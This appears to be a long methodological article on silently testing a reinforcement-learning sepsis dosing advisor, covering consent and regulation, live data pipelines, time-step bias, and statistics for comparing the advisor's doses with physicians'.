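**United States.** The Common Rule, the federal regulation on human research, treats a study that uses identifiable private records as involving human subjects even if researchers never speak to the patients. A review board can waive consent on grounds like those quoted above. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has allowed similar waivers for minimal-risk investigations since January 2024. Hospitals also need a waiver under the health privacy rules if they use identifiable records for research without the patient's authorisation.

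The advisor may not legally be a device. A 2016 law excludes some software that supports clinicians, provided they can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and the FDA revised its guidance on that exclusion in January 2026. Clinicians would struggle to review a policy learned from hundreds of patient clusters, so the exclusion may not apply. If the advisor is a device, the study may be exempt from the investigational rules, may need only a review board's oversight or, if the risk is significant, may also need FDA approval. The sponsor makes the first assessment of risk, as Hardian Health notes. The assessment depends on how the study uses the device, so the same software could pose little risk while its recommendations are hidden from physicians and a significant risk once they are displayed. It is unsettled whether software that only reads a patient's record is being used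 "on" the patient, as the FDA's definition of a subject requires.

### When the silent advisor raises an alarm

At 02:00 a hypothetical man with septic shock has a mean arterial pressure of 54 mmHg. His lactate has risen from 3 to 5 mmol/L, and his chart shows no vasopressor. The advisor recommends norepinephrine, but it cannot determine why none is charted. His physicians may have missed his decline while they treated another emergency, a nurse may have started the drug at 01:50 and not yet charted it, or the physicians and his family may have agreed that evening to limit treatment.

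Suppose such alarms occur at 360 of the 7,200 decision points, in 150 of the 400 patients, and an independent doctor would agree for 36 of the 360 alarms that the patient needed more treatment. The protocol has to specify what happens at each alarm.

Under a rule of never intervening, all 36 patients rely on the unit's ordinary safeguards, as they would have without the study, and the study doesn't influence the physicians' decisions that are compared with the software's. Investigators can defend the rule on the ground that nobody knows whether the advice is any good. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI in sepsis, raises a related worry that randomised studies of silent software may assign some patients to a group where staff withhold information they could have acted on. The defence is weakest when an investigator is watching in real time, because a doctor who sees a pressure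 of 54 in the chart has a reason to call the ward whatever she thinks of the software. Investigators can seal the output until the patient leaves intensive care, so that nobody learns of an alarm in time to act. They should tell the ethics committee that they chose to do so.

Intervening on every alarm would help some of the 36, but it would also produce 324 calls about patients who did not need more treatment, and some physicians would raise the dose because of the call. The study would then expose patients to the advice before testing it. If the first call came halfway through a patient's 18 decisions on average, 1,350 decisions, or 19% of the total, would follow a call and no longer show independent care. These decisions would come from the patients about whom the advisor and the physicians disagreed most. The study would also inform patients' management, so it could not use the MHRA's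 exemption, and the argument for waiving consent would be much weaker.

Under a third rule, the computer responds to each alarm by sending the patient's chart to an independent clinician who does not see the advice. It also sends her a randomly chosen chart without an alarm, so that she can't infer an alarm from the request. She decides whether she would call the treating team about each patient now. If so, she tells them about the low blood pressure and the missing vasopressor, but she can't mention the advice because she doesn't know it.

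Reviewing 720 charts at five minutes each would take 60 hours over the whole study. Having someone available at all hours is the larger burden, because a review the next morning would be too late for this patient. Even a one-hour wait carries some risk in septic shock. If the reviewer calls about the 36 undertreated patients and 4 from the random charts, care changes for at most 40 patients. If half of each patient's decisions are still to come at the time of the call, about 360 decisions, or 5% of the total, would follow a call. Analysts can mark these decisions and report the results with and without them, though excluding them also removes data from some of the sickest patients.

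Independent review is the best of these rules if the hospital can staff it, but it does not keep the study completely silent, because the advisor's alarm determines which charts the clinician reads and so indirectly affects care. The ethics committee and the device regulator need to know that. Investigators can avoid this by choosing charts with a simple rule that ignores the advisor, such as a mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg for an hour with no vasopressor charted. Patients flagged only by the advisor would then get no extra review, but nobody has yet shown that its alarms identify patients who need it.

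## Running the advisor on live hospital data

Physicians at the bedside know about a drug as soon as a nurse starts it, but the advisor can account for it only after a person or device has recorded it and the hospital's computers have passed the entry on. Each recommendation in a silent study therefore depends on people, devices and software that a test on stored records mostly bypasses.

Researchers usually train such software on a data warehouse, a copy of the hospital's records that engineers have cleaned and reorganised for research. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for running researchers' models inside the live record at Stanford. Stanford's warehouse is several processing steps away from the live database, so the team had to match each field in one to its counterpart in the other. They then silently ran 12 models that predict laboratory results, and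 the models' measured performance differed from the estimates on stored data.

The warehouse is also slow. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) report in *Mind the Performance Gap* that new entries at the University of Michigan took between a day and a week to reach it. The team built a faster route with a delay of less than eight hours. That was adequate for a daily score of infection risk, but an advisor that recommends a dose every four hours could miss two decisions in that time.

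### One recommendation, from bedside to dose

A hypothetical man weighing 80 kg has septic shock and is already on norepinephrine. His next recommendation is due at 12:00.

| Step | What can fail | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | A blocked line or a moving patient gives a false reading | Value, device and time of measurement |
| Entry in the record | The value arrives late, or staff correct it afterwards | Time of entry and every earlier version |
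| Transfer to the advisor | The feed stops, or the software reads the wrong field | Time of each request and reply, with any error |
| Unit conversion | The software assumes the wrong unit, weight or drug concentration | Original value and unit, converted value |
| Filling of missing values | An old or estimated value replaces a current one | Source and age of each filled value |
| State assignment | An unusual patient goes into the nearest group anyway | State, and distance from the centre of the group |
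| Recommendation | The dose arrives too late, or from the wrong software version | Both doses, software version and time of issue |

The log must record both when blood was drawn and when the result appeared. Suppose a nurse takes blood at 11:40 and the laboratory reports a lactate of 4.6 mmol/L at 12:25. At noon, the latest result in the record is 2.8, from a sample taken at 08:10. If the log held only the time of the draw, a later replay could use the 4.6 at noon, before that result was available.

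Corrections cause a similar problem. Suppose the nurse enters the man's mean arterial pressure at 11:50 as 75 instead of 57, and corrects it at 12:20. Anyone who opens the chart after that sees 57, but the noon recommendation used 75. The team can explain the recommendation only if the computer saved the inputs it used at noon. Corbin and colleagues save every output with the patient's identifier, the time stamps and the input values.

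The software should take doses from the infusion pump or the nurse's record of what was given, because orders are not always carried out. If a physician orders 500 mL of fluid but the patient's drip fails, an advisor that reads orders will count fluid the patient never received. The comparison with physicians' care will be wrong too, because it will include the same fluid. The log should record what happened to each order. The opposite error occurs when staff give fluid in an emergency and chart it an hour later, so the advisor misses that fluid until then.

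Some unit conversion errors are easy to catch. A laboratory that reports lactate in mg/dL would send 36 for a value of 4 mmol/L, and a simple range check would reject it. Errors in drug concentration are harder to catch. The man's pump delivers 6 mL an hour from a syringe that contains 80 micrograms of norepinephrine per millilitre. That is 480 micrograms an hour, or 8 a minute, and dividing by 80 kg gives 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute. If the nurse has switched to a double-strength syringe and the software still uses the old concentration, it will calculate 0.10 when the true dose is 0.20. Both are ordinary doses, so a range check would miss the error, but they fall in different levels of the five-level dose scale in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025).

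Next, the software fills in missing measurements. *Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Data* (2022) describes a common method for sepsis records. Each measurement is carried forward for a limited time, set separately for each variable, and any values still missing are filled in from similar records. If the limit for lactate is four hours, a result from 08:10 is used until 12:10. In stored data, the most similar record may come from later in the same patient's stay. Those later records don't exist yet when the advisor runs live, so the team should choose a fixed set of reference patients before the study starts.

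Live records can also have more gaps than the final ones. *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand* compared two models with a British hospital trust's existing method of planning admissions. The existing method appeared to do better on stored data, but the simpler of the two models predicted better live. The fuller model's performance fell more because it relied on assessments before surgery, which were less complete in the live data.

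The software then assigns the man to a state. In designs like the AI Clinician's, it can always find a nearest group, even for a patient who resembles nobody in the training data. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024) turned this kind of design into a standard test problem for learning programs. The advisor could refuse to recommend a dose when the distance to the nearest group is too great. COMPOSER, a program that predicts sepsis, does something similar. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* describes how it labels unfamiliar patients and suspect data as indeterminate instead of giving a prediction. Sun and Tang use a neural network that condenses the patient's whole history into 128 numbers, so a wrong pressure reading at noon could still affect the recommendation at 16:00, after the nurse has corrected it.

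Finally, the advisor outputs its two recommended doses and the computer timestamps them. Corbin and colleagues support starting this process either on a schedule or in response to an event, such as a physician placing an order. Software that runs on a schedule must first find out who is in the unit. Ötles and colleagues had identified inpatients in stored data by an administrative code, but that code can change during a stay, so for the live study they used the hospital's census of occupied beds.

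### How fixed time steps reverse cause and effect

Even perfect data can mislead a program that learns from fixed time steps. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is steady at 70 mmHg until 09:10, when it drops to 52. Her physicians start norepinephrine at 09:20. By 09:40 the pressure is 68, and it stays there until noon. The times make it clear that the pressure fell before she received the drug and recovered afterward.

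A program with four-hour steps records a single blood pressure for 08:00 to 12:00, usually the average. If the pressure is 70 mmHg for 70 minutes, 52 for 30 minutes and 68 for 140 minutes, the average is 67, which is above the usual target of 65 and doesn't show the half-hour drop. What the program learns about norepinephrine then depends on which window's pressure it uses as the value before treatment.

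| How the analyst builds the step | Pressure before | Action | Pressure after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual times | 52 | Start norepinephrine | 68 |
| Pressure and drug from the same window | 67 | Start norepinephrine | 71 (average from 12:00 to 16:00) |
| Pressure from the window before the drug | 70 (average from 04:00 to 08:00) | Start norepinephrine | 67 |

In the second row, most of the 67 comes from readings taken after the drug had started to work. Frost and colleagues call this look-ahead bias, citing Tang and colleagues' *Off by a Beat*. It is a particular problem for a silent study because the average pressure for 08:00 to 12:00 isn't available at 08:00. An advisor trained on such averages must therefore use a different kind of input when it runs live.

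Sun and Tang adopt the recommended correction, which is to take the observations from the window before the action. This removes the look-ahead and gives the third row. But the data now show a patient with healthy blood pressure who receives norepinephrine and gets slightly worse, so the drop that prompted the treatment appears to result from it. If analysts recorded the lowest pressure in each window instead of the average, the apparent drop would be larger, from 70 to 52.

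### Frost's simulated trial

Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens in real records. They searched the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin for pairs of events in which a nurse or physician appeared to react to a blood glucose result. In 39,342 pairs, a high glucose result preceded an increase in insulin, and in 2,049, a low result preceded a reduction or a stop. They grouped the records into time steps of one to four hours, using the corrected alignment.

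More than 70% of the pairs appeared in reverse order even with one-hour steps, and the share rose as the steps got longer. This is less surprising given that the median gap between a high glucose reading and the response was 14 minutes. Two events 14 minutes apart, starting at a random moment, fall within the same one-hour step 77% of the time and the same four-hour step 94% of the time. Averaging also hid many dangerously high or low readings and merged separate dose changes into one.

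To test whether the distortion matters without risking harm to real patients, the team used a diabetes simulator that the FDA accepts in place of animal studies. They simulated 30 patients (10 adults, 10 adolescents and 10 children). The team used 18 for training, six for choosing between versions and six for the final test. A reasonably good but imperfect insulin program took the physician's place, making decisions at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours.

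The team then trained three kinds of learning program on the resulting records. One only imitated the simulated physician, and the other two were designed to improve on it. The team trained each kind on the data with its original timing and on versions regrouped into steps of ten minutes, two hours and four hours. They repeated every training run 50 times, then had the programs treat the test patients.

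The two programs that tried to improve on the physician clearly did so when trained on data with the original timing. Longer steps gave worse results. With four-hour steps, every program did worse than the simulated physician, and up to 60% worse than the programs trained on the original data. The ten-minute version also did worse than the original, even though it contained no averages. It split a single two-hour infusion into twelve decisions, which may have given errors more chances to build up.

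A retrospective test would not have revealed the failure. The team used fitted Q-evaluation, a standard form of off-policy evaluation, to estimate each program's performance from stored data. The estimates were fairly accurate for programs trained on the original timing, but 1.5 to 3 times better than the actual results for programs trained on two-hour and four-hour steps.

The experiment simulated diabetes, and its numbers do not carry over to sepsis. Glucose is one measurement with a well-understood response to one drug, while a sepsis advisor deals with dozens of measurements and two treatments. The simulated physician also acted at random times, whereas real physicians act sooner when a patient deteriorates. And the team tested only "model-free" methods, which, unlike the AI Clinician, do not first estimate how patients move from state to state. But the reversal does not depend on the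 disease. It will occur wherever staff respond to a change within minutes and analysts group the records by the hour, and physicians often respond that fast to falling blood pressure.

The authors recommend keeping the natural intervals between decisions. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, had earlier proposed methods that do so. The main change is in the discount, which depends on the time that has actually passed:

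value of an action = reward + γ^Δt × V(s′)

where Δt is the time until the next decision. With γ at 0.99 per hour, the next state counts for 0.995 of its value if the physicians decide again in half an hour and 0.961 if they wait four hours. Few researchers work this way. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had regrouped their data into regular steps, and only one explicitly modelled irregular timing.

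### Choosing a step length for sepsis

Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours using records from 18,377 intensive-care stays for sepsis, with a mortality of 5.9%. They kept the patients, learning method and performance measures the same. A policy that works in four-hour steps cannot be tested directly on hourly data, so they wrote rules to translate between the two. For example, a four-hour recommendation became four identical hourly ones.

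The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, so a policy's estimated value is roughly a survival percentage. The physicians' value was 94.1. On test data in four-hour steps, the policies trained on one-, two- and four-hour steps each had an estimated value of 94.9, and the eight-hour policy had 94.4, all with margins of about two points either way. On hourly test data, the estimates varied more, from 93.3 for the eight-hour policy to 97.6 for the four-hour one. But the 97.6 estimate had an effective sample size of only 26, from a test set of about 2,750 stays. Effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would carry as much information.

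The paper concludes that one-hour and two-hour policies were the best and most stable overall. That is fair, but their advantage was slight and appeared with only one of the two versions of the learning method. The researchers chose the minimum effective sample sizes by hand. They also excluded stays shorter than eight hours, which may have biased the sample. The learned policies' dosing patterns differed greatly from the physicians'.

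A more basic difficulty is that all the study's results are retrospective estimates on regrouped data, and estimates of this kind proved too favourable in the diabetes simulator. No one gave the recommended doses to a patient, real or virtual. The study is good evidence that the usual four-hour step has no special merit in sepsis, but it cannot show that a one-hour step is safe. In the insulin records, even one-hour steps reversed most of the pairs.

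Investigators also can't shorten a trained advisor's time step by running it more often. Suppose its top recommendation is 600 mL of fluid over four hours, and the team runs it every hour. If each recommendation is displayed or analysed as an hourly dose, the recommended total over four hours becomes 2.4 litres. To use a different time step, investigators need to train a new policy with its own dose levels.

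### Comparing live advice with the final record

Ötles and colleagues devised a way to separate faults in the data path from real changes in patients. Their model predicted infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, and ran silently on 26,864 hospital stays from July 2020 to June 2021. Afterwards, they extracted data for the same stays from the data warehouse and ran the model again. Any difference between the two runs had to come from the data path, because the patients were the same.

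The model's AUROC was 0.778 on the previous year's stored data and 0.767 on live data. When the live year's data were re-extracted from the warehouse, it was 0.783. The small decline therefore came entirely from the data path rather than the change in patients, although these differences were well within the margin of error. Of the model's 8,070 input variables, 77% differed at least once between the live and final versions, and 20% differed in more than 1% of patient-days. The live system also failed on 10 of 356 days. The two versions gave drastically different risk scores in 46 stays, 41 of which included many days when the live system had failed.

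A dosing advisor has no AUROC, but investigators can count how often its recommendation changes. For each decision point in the hypothetical study of 400 patients, they would run the locked software three more times:

1. On the inputs the computer stored at the time. This should reproduce the live recommendation exactly. If it doesn't, the software or its settings have changed.
2. On the final record, extracted perhaps 30 days after the last patient leaves, but without any entry or correction made after the decision point. A different dose here indicates a fault in transfer, field matching or conversion.
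3. On the final record with every measurement and dose filed under the time it happened, up to the decision point. Further differences come from late and corrected entries.

For the man's noon recommendation, the first two runs would use a pressure of 75 and a lactate of 2.8, and the third would use 57 and 4.6. The recommendation would probably change only in the third run. The second run is possible only if the hospital keeps the time of each entry and any earlier versions. A count of available data, such as the one XP1 registered as an outcome, would not reveal the problem, because both fields were filled at noon.

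Suppose 6,900 decision points had a live recommendation on time. The second run gives a different dose level at 207 of them (3%), and the third at 690 (10%). The margin of error on the 10% is about 1.8 percentage points after allowing for repeated decisions in the same patient. The team should report the 300 missing recommendations separately, because the final record may well yield a dose for most of them, which would hide the failure.

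Frequent advice of "none" can make the overall figure look better than it should, as it did with the AI Clinician's 58% agreement on vasopressors. If at least one of the two runs recommends a vasopressor at only 2,000 decision points, and the recommended level differs between runs at 500 of them, the advice is unstable in a quarter of those cases.

The test measures how well the results on stored records represent the software that physicians would use. It does not measure which dose was better, and an advisor that recommended the same dose for every patient would get a perfect score. When the live and final recommendations differ, analysts should compare the physicians' treatment with the live recommendation, because that is the one physicians would have seen.

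### Other hospitals and later years

An advisor that works in one place and period may not work in another, even when the data path is sound. Researchers call the ability to work across settings transportability. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* describes a widely used sepsis prediction model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems. Its developers used data from 2013 to 2015. At Michigan, on data from 2018 and 2019, the model performed worse than expected and produced many false alerts. Both the hospital and the years had changed, so it is impossible to tell from this result alone which was responsible.

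Sometimes live data differ from earlier data only in what staff write down. *From prediction to practice* reports a 13-month silent test of a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. Its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.61. The most useful input had been the reason for the appointment, and the share of patients for whom staff entered "None Given" fell from about 13% to 15% to 5% or 6%. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* likewise attributes weaker results in a three-month silent run to changes in documentation and in the mix of patients.

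The Michigan infection model still ranked patients about as well as before, as measured by AUROC, but its predicted probabilities became less accurate. Its Brier score, which measures the error in those probabilities (lower is better), rose from 0.163 to 0.189. Ötles and colleagues estimated that nearly all of the increase came from the change of year. Similarly, a dosing advisor might still recommend more norepinephrine for sicker patients, but too much for all of them.

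Moving the advisor from intensive care to the emergency department would be a larger change than moving it between two similar units. Emergency patients may not have had their first litres of fluid, and many of their blood results are still pending. An advisor trained on intensive care data would fill in the missing results with values typical of patients further into treatment. The emergency department therefore needs its own silent study, with separate results for the first few hours.

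Suppose the advisor runs at two hospitals and recommends a vasopressor at 28% of decision points in the first and 40% in the second. The second may have sicker patients, or its nurses may chart a cuff pressure once an hour while the first hospital stores an arterial-line reading every minute. Staff can manually compare the advisor's inputs with the bedside charts at 100 random decision points from each hospital. If the inputs are right, the team can check whether the gap remains among patients with similar blood pressures and lactates. The chart comparison is worth repeating within one hospital whenever it changes its laboratory equipment, infusion pumps or record software, using decision points from the weeks before and after the change.

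## Comparing the advisor's doses with physicians' doses

When the advisor and a physician choose different doses, investigators can't tell from the difference alone which dose is wrong. Anything else they learn depends on whose dose they compare with the advice and how they summarise thousands of differences.

### Three comparators

| Comparator | What it measures | Main sources of bias |
|---|---|---|
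| Dose the patient received | How far the advice departs from actual care | Bedside information missing from the record; delays in giving treatment; dose changes between decision points |
| Dose an off-duty physician proposes before seeing the advice | How far the advice departs from an independent opinion based on the same record | No examination of the patient; no time pressure; no responsibility for the result |
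| Rating by a panel that does not know who chose the dose | Whether experts find the dose acceptable | Preference for familiar practice; clues to the source; knowledge of how the patient fared |

The dose a patient received is available for nearly every decision, but it is not always the dose the physicians wanted at that moment. *Understanding How Clinicians Personalize Fluid and Vasopressor Decisions in Early Sepsis Management* (Munroe, Weinstein and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 550 American critical care clinicians. About 38% said they often or always place a central line, a catheter in a large vein, to start a vasopressor. A physician who decides on norepinephrine at 08:05 may therefore start it much later. Averaging doses over time can also hide differences. If a patient gets no norepinephrine for two hours and then 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute for two hours, the average is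 0.10, which would appear to match a steady recommended dose of 0.10 perfectly. Investigators should therefore compare the highest dose as well.

An off-duty physician's proposal has neither problem, but she can't examine the patient. Munroe's team varied the examination findings in some of their written cases. When the patient seemed short of fluid, 67% of respondents would have given more fluid, compared with 27% when the patient seemed overloaded. If nobody charted those findings, the off-duty physician and the advisor may agree and both be wrong.

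A panel can judge whether a dose is acceptable, which is useful when more than one dose would be. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, used panels to test software that recommends insulin doses. In one comparison, reviewers who saw the software's plan and the treating physician's plan for the same patients preferred the software's 64.2% of the time, and 65.8% when they repeated the review at least two weeks later. These similar totals don't show that the reviewers made the same choice in each case, because two unrelated sets of choices with those totals would match about 55% of the time. A team that repeats a review should therefore report how often individual verdicts changed.

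The protocol for the hypothetical 400-patient study already includes the first two comparators, with off-duty physicians proposing doses at one random decision per patient. The team should add a panel to review the largest disagreements, mixed with random cases so that panelists can't assume something is wrong. The panel should see both doses in the same format, rounded to amounts a physician would order, and should not know whether the patient survived.

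### One patient, four decisions

The following hypothetical example shows the recorded doses and the stored advice for the first four decisions about the woman with pneumonia from the first example. Fluid is in millilitres per four hours, and norepinephrine is in micrograms per kilogram per minute.

| Time | Fluid given | Fluid advised | Norepinephrine given | Norepinephrine advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
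| 08:00 | 600 | 400 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 12:00 | 100 | 300 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 16:00 | 100 | 100 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 20:00 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

The *signed difference* is the advised dose minus the given dose. The differences are −200, +200, 0 and 0 for fluid, and +0.05, +0.02, −0.02 and −0.05 for norepinephrine, so both average zero. The average signed difference can show whether the advisor generally recommends more or less than physicians give, but here it suggests perfect agreement despite several disagreements.

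The *absolute difference* ignores the sign. It averages 100 mL for fluid and 0.035 for norepinephrine.

*Concordance* is the share of decisions at which the two doses agree within a stated tolerance. Suppose the protocol allows a difference of 100 mL for fluid and 0.02 for norepinephrine. Her fluid doses agree at 16:00 and 20:00 and her norepinephrine doses at 12:00 and 16:00, so concordance is 50% for each. Both agree only at 16:00, so concordance for the complete treatment is 25%. A report should state whether its figure is for one drug or the complete treatment. The tolerance should be in millilitres and micrograms, because two very different doses can fall within the same level on an advisor's scale.

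Wang and colleagues used a percentage instead. They counted "clinical agreement" when the software and the panel changed the insulin dose in the same direction and their doses differed by no more than 20%, which happened 81% of the time. A percentage works less well for vasopressors, because a percentage difference can't be calculated when the given dose is zero, as it is at 08:00, and 20% of a very high dose is a large amount of drug. A protocol can combine an absolute limit with a separate rule for whether the patient is on the drug.

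The direction of disagreement is clearest when the team considers both drugs together. At 08:00 the advisor recommends less fluid and more norepinephrine than the physicians, which is a different treatment strategy. At noon it recommends more of both, which is more intensive treatment. An analyst who looked only at norepinephrine would put these two decisions in the same category.

The *timing difference* is the gap between the advisor's first recommendation of a vasopressor and the physicians' first dose. Here the advisor is four hours earlier. The team can calculate this difference only for patients in whom both events happen. Suppose that in the full study both happen in 160 patients, only the advisor recommends a vasopressor in 60, only the physicians give one in 20, and neither happens in 160. A median timing difference would cover only the 160 patients with both events. The team has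 to report separately the 80 patients for whom the advisor and physicians disagreed about whether to give a vasopressor at all.

### Agreement beyond chance

The AI Clinician and physicians agreed on vasopressor doses 58% of the time, but in most of those cases both chose none, so investigators need a measure of agreement that accounts for chance. Drudi, Mollura and colleagues (2024), in *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, rebuilt the AI Clinician's design with 20,496 intensive-care stays from the same Boston hospital. Physicians gave no vasopressor in about 85% of four-hour steps.

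Suppose an advisor recommends no vasopressor 70% of the time, and agrees with the physicians on whether to give one at 76% of decisions. If its choices were unrelated to theirs, the two would still both choose "none" at 0.85 × 0.70 = 59.5% of decisions and both choose the drug at 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5%, for a total of 64%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

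which here is (0.76 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or 0.33. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A useless advisor that always recommended "none" would agree with the physicians 85% of the time, more than the real one, but its kappa would be 0.

Kappa also depends on how common treatment is, so a team should be careful when comparing it between a unit where 15% of decisions involve a vasopressor and one where 40% do. Unweighted kappa counts small and large dose differences the same, or ignores both if the categories are only "some" and "none". A weighted version gives larger penalties to larger gaps between dose levels. It also helps to report a simpler figure, such as how often both parties chose a vasopressor when at least one did. In this example, at least one party chose a vasopressor at 34.5% of decisions and both did at 10.5%, so the figure is only 30%.

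Matching totals are even weaker evidence. Drudi and colleagues report that physicians and the advisor with the full set of variables each chose high vasopressor doses about 4% of the time. If those choices were unrelated, both would choose a high dose at only 0.16% of decisions, or about 11 of the 6,900 with usable advice in the hypothetical study.

### Rare large errors

Suppose one advisor differs from the given norepinephrine dose by 0.02 at every decision. Another matches the dose exactly at 98% of decisions and differs by 1.0, a very large amount, at the other 2%. Both have an average absolute difference of 0.02. With a tolerance of 0.02, concordance is 100% for the first advisor and 98% for the second, yet the second would have recommended a dangerous change at 138 of 6,900 decisions.

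For the second advisor, the median difference and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the values, are both zero. XP1's investigators planned to report these two measures for evaluators' doses, according to Syfrah's copy of the registry entry. Both are reasonable descriptions of a typical case, but they can miss rare, large differences. A team therefore also needs the 95th and 99th percentiles, the largest difference in each direction, and the number of cases beyond a limit set in advance. A physician should then read every case beyond that limit. Some will be charting errors, and in others the advisor may have been right.

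### How much physicians disagree

A difference of 0.05 between the advisor's dose and the physician's means little if two physicians would differ by as much. In the survey by Munroe and colleagues, 60.8% of respondents would give more fluid to a patient who had already received two litres, so two respondents picked at random would agree 52% of the time (0.608² + 0.392²). After five litres, 92.7% would start a vasopressor, and two respondents would agree 86% of the time. An advisor that recommends against starting one after five litres therefore disagrees with nearly all respondents, whereas after one litre 45% of them would also not start one.

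These figures probably overstate the disagreement about any single patient, because the team also varied blood pressure and other findings between cases. Only 4.9% of the people invited took part, so the respondents may not be typical. But physicians also differ on more basic choices. In *Heterogeneity in Responding to Clinical Vignettes Depicting Sepsis*, a substantial number of participants recommended no fluid even at the start, and fewer than 40% began antibiotics immediately.

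A silent study can measure the disagreement directly if several off-duty physicians consider the same decision. Suppose three of them review the woman's 08:00 record and propose norepinephrine doses of 0, 0.05 and 0.10. The average difference between pairs of physicians is 0.067. The advisor's dose of 0.05 differs from theirs by an average of 0.033, so the advisor seems to agree with the physicians more closely than they agree with one another.

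This comparison favours any advisor that chooses middling doses. If physicians' doses follow a bell curve, a program that always recommended their average would be about 30% closer to a typical physician than another physician would be. It would seem to outperform physicians without any insight into the patient. It is fairer to treat the advisor as one more physician and compare everyone's doses with the same reference. Wang's team did this for 40 patients, using insulin doses agreed by a panel as the reference. The average error was 1.46 units for junior physicians, 1.27 for intermediate ones, 1.18 for the software and 0.95 for senior ones. This design doesn't fully remove the advantage, since a panel's consensus is also likely to be a middling dose. Investigators can check for this by adding a dummy advisor that always gives the average dose for patients with similar blood pressure and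 lactate. If the real advisor does no better than the dummy, its agreement with physicians is unimpressive.

### Evaluators' doses before and after the advice

Of the two doses that each XP1 evaluator proposes, only the one before the advice is an independent comparator. Suppose an evaluator proposes 0.04, sees a recommendation of 0.10 and changes her answer to 0.07. Her influence score is the share of the gap that she closed:

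(dose after − dose before) / (advised dose − dose before) = (0.07 − 0.04) / (0.10 − 0.04) = 0.5

The gap between the physician's dose and the advisor's has halved, from 0.06 to 0.03. This is evidence that the advisor persuaded her, not that its advice was good. The score is undefined when her first dose equals the advisor's and varies widely when the two are close, so analysts should set a minimum gap for calculating it.

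An average score is also hard to interpret by itself. A score of 0.5 could mean that evaluators accept good advice and reject bad advice, or that they move halfway toward all advice, which would be worrying. To distinguish these, the team can include a few recommendations that a separate group has altered to be clearly wrong, and tell the evaluators afterwards. Evaluators may also change their doses simply because they thought about the case again. The team can measure this by asking for a second dose in some cases without showing any advice.

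A physician who is asked twice may also stick to her first answer to seem consistent. The AI Clinician's developers avoided this problem in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, an experiment with 86 intensive-care doctors in which some saw a patient with the advice and others saw the same patient without it. With the advice, doses varied more between doctors when the recommended dose was above what doctors chose unaided, and less when it was below. A team that wants to know how much physicians normally disagree must therefore use the doses they proposed before any advice. Ideally, it should collect all of those doses before showing any recommendations, because an evaluator who has seen 20 recommendations may begin to anticipate the next one.

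After seeing the advice, XP1's evaluators also rate it. Suppose 400 ratings in the hypothetical study come out like this.

| Rating of the advised dose | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly too low | 8 | −2 |
| Possibly too low | 60 | −1 |
| Likely appropriate | 260 | 0 |
| Possibly too high | 60 | +1 |
| Certainly too high | 12 | +2 |

The average score is 0.02, almost exactly "appropriate", because the doses rated too high cancel out those rated too low. Yet evaluators were certain that 20 of the 400 doses (5%) were wrong. The report should give the count in each category, separately for fluid and vasopressor doses.

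The labels also combine the direction of an error with the evaluator's certainty, and leave out its size. An evaluator may be certain that a dose is slightly too high, or suspect that it is ten times too high. The questions for XP2, the follow-up study with visible advice, address this better. Syfrah's copy of that entry includes a question on whether the clinician would intervene if the advised dose were about to be given automatically. A slightly high dose would probably get a "no". Both kinds of question need a benchmark, so evaluators should also rate some of the doses that patients received, without knowing which doses came from the advisor. If they are certain that 5% of the doses patients received are wrong too, the advisor's 5% looks less alarming, though the errors may still differ in severity.

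### Repeated patients and repeated evaluators

The protocol's analysis plan counted the 7,200 decisions as about 1,180 independent ones, because decisions about the same patient tend to be similar. It divided 7,200 by the *design effect*, the factor by which correlation within patients increases the variance of an average. With 18 decisions per patient and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the design effect was 1 + 17 × 0.3 = 6.1. *Sample size calculations based on a difference in medians* applies the same formula to a trial of electrodes placed in patients. With ten electrodes per patient and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, and each group needs 90 electrodes instead of 32.

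More frequent advice would add little information. If the advisor ran every hour, there would be 72 decisions per patient and 28,800 in total. At the same correlation, the design effect would be 22.3, and the decisions would carry as much information as about 1,290 independent ones, only 9% more than before. However often the advisor ran, 400 patients could never supply the equivalent of more than 400 / 0.3, or about 1,330, independent decisions. Decisions an hour apart would probably be more alike than decisions four hours apart, so the real gain would be even smaller.

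The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and the true figure may differ between fluid and vasopressor, or between average differences and rare large ones. A method called the bootstrap avoids this assumption. The computer draws 400 patients at random from the study, allowing repeats, and keeps all the decisions of each patient it draws. It recalculates the concordance or kappa, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The method also works when patients stay for different lengths of time.

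Sampling one decision per patient for the evaluators removes this problem, but ratings from the same evaluator are still correlated because some evaluators are stricter than others. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the equivalent problem with patients who share a medical practice, where ignoring the grouping makes confidence intervals too narrow. Suppose ten evaluators rate 40 cases each and the correlation between one evaluator's ratings is 0.05. The design effect is 2.95, so the 400 ratings give about as much information as 136 independent ones. The margin of error on the 5% of doses rated certainly wrong grows from about 2 percentage points to nearly 4. If 20 evaluators rated 20 cases each, the 400 ratings would be equivalent to about 205 independent ones.

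### The Clinician Turing Test

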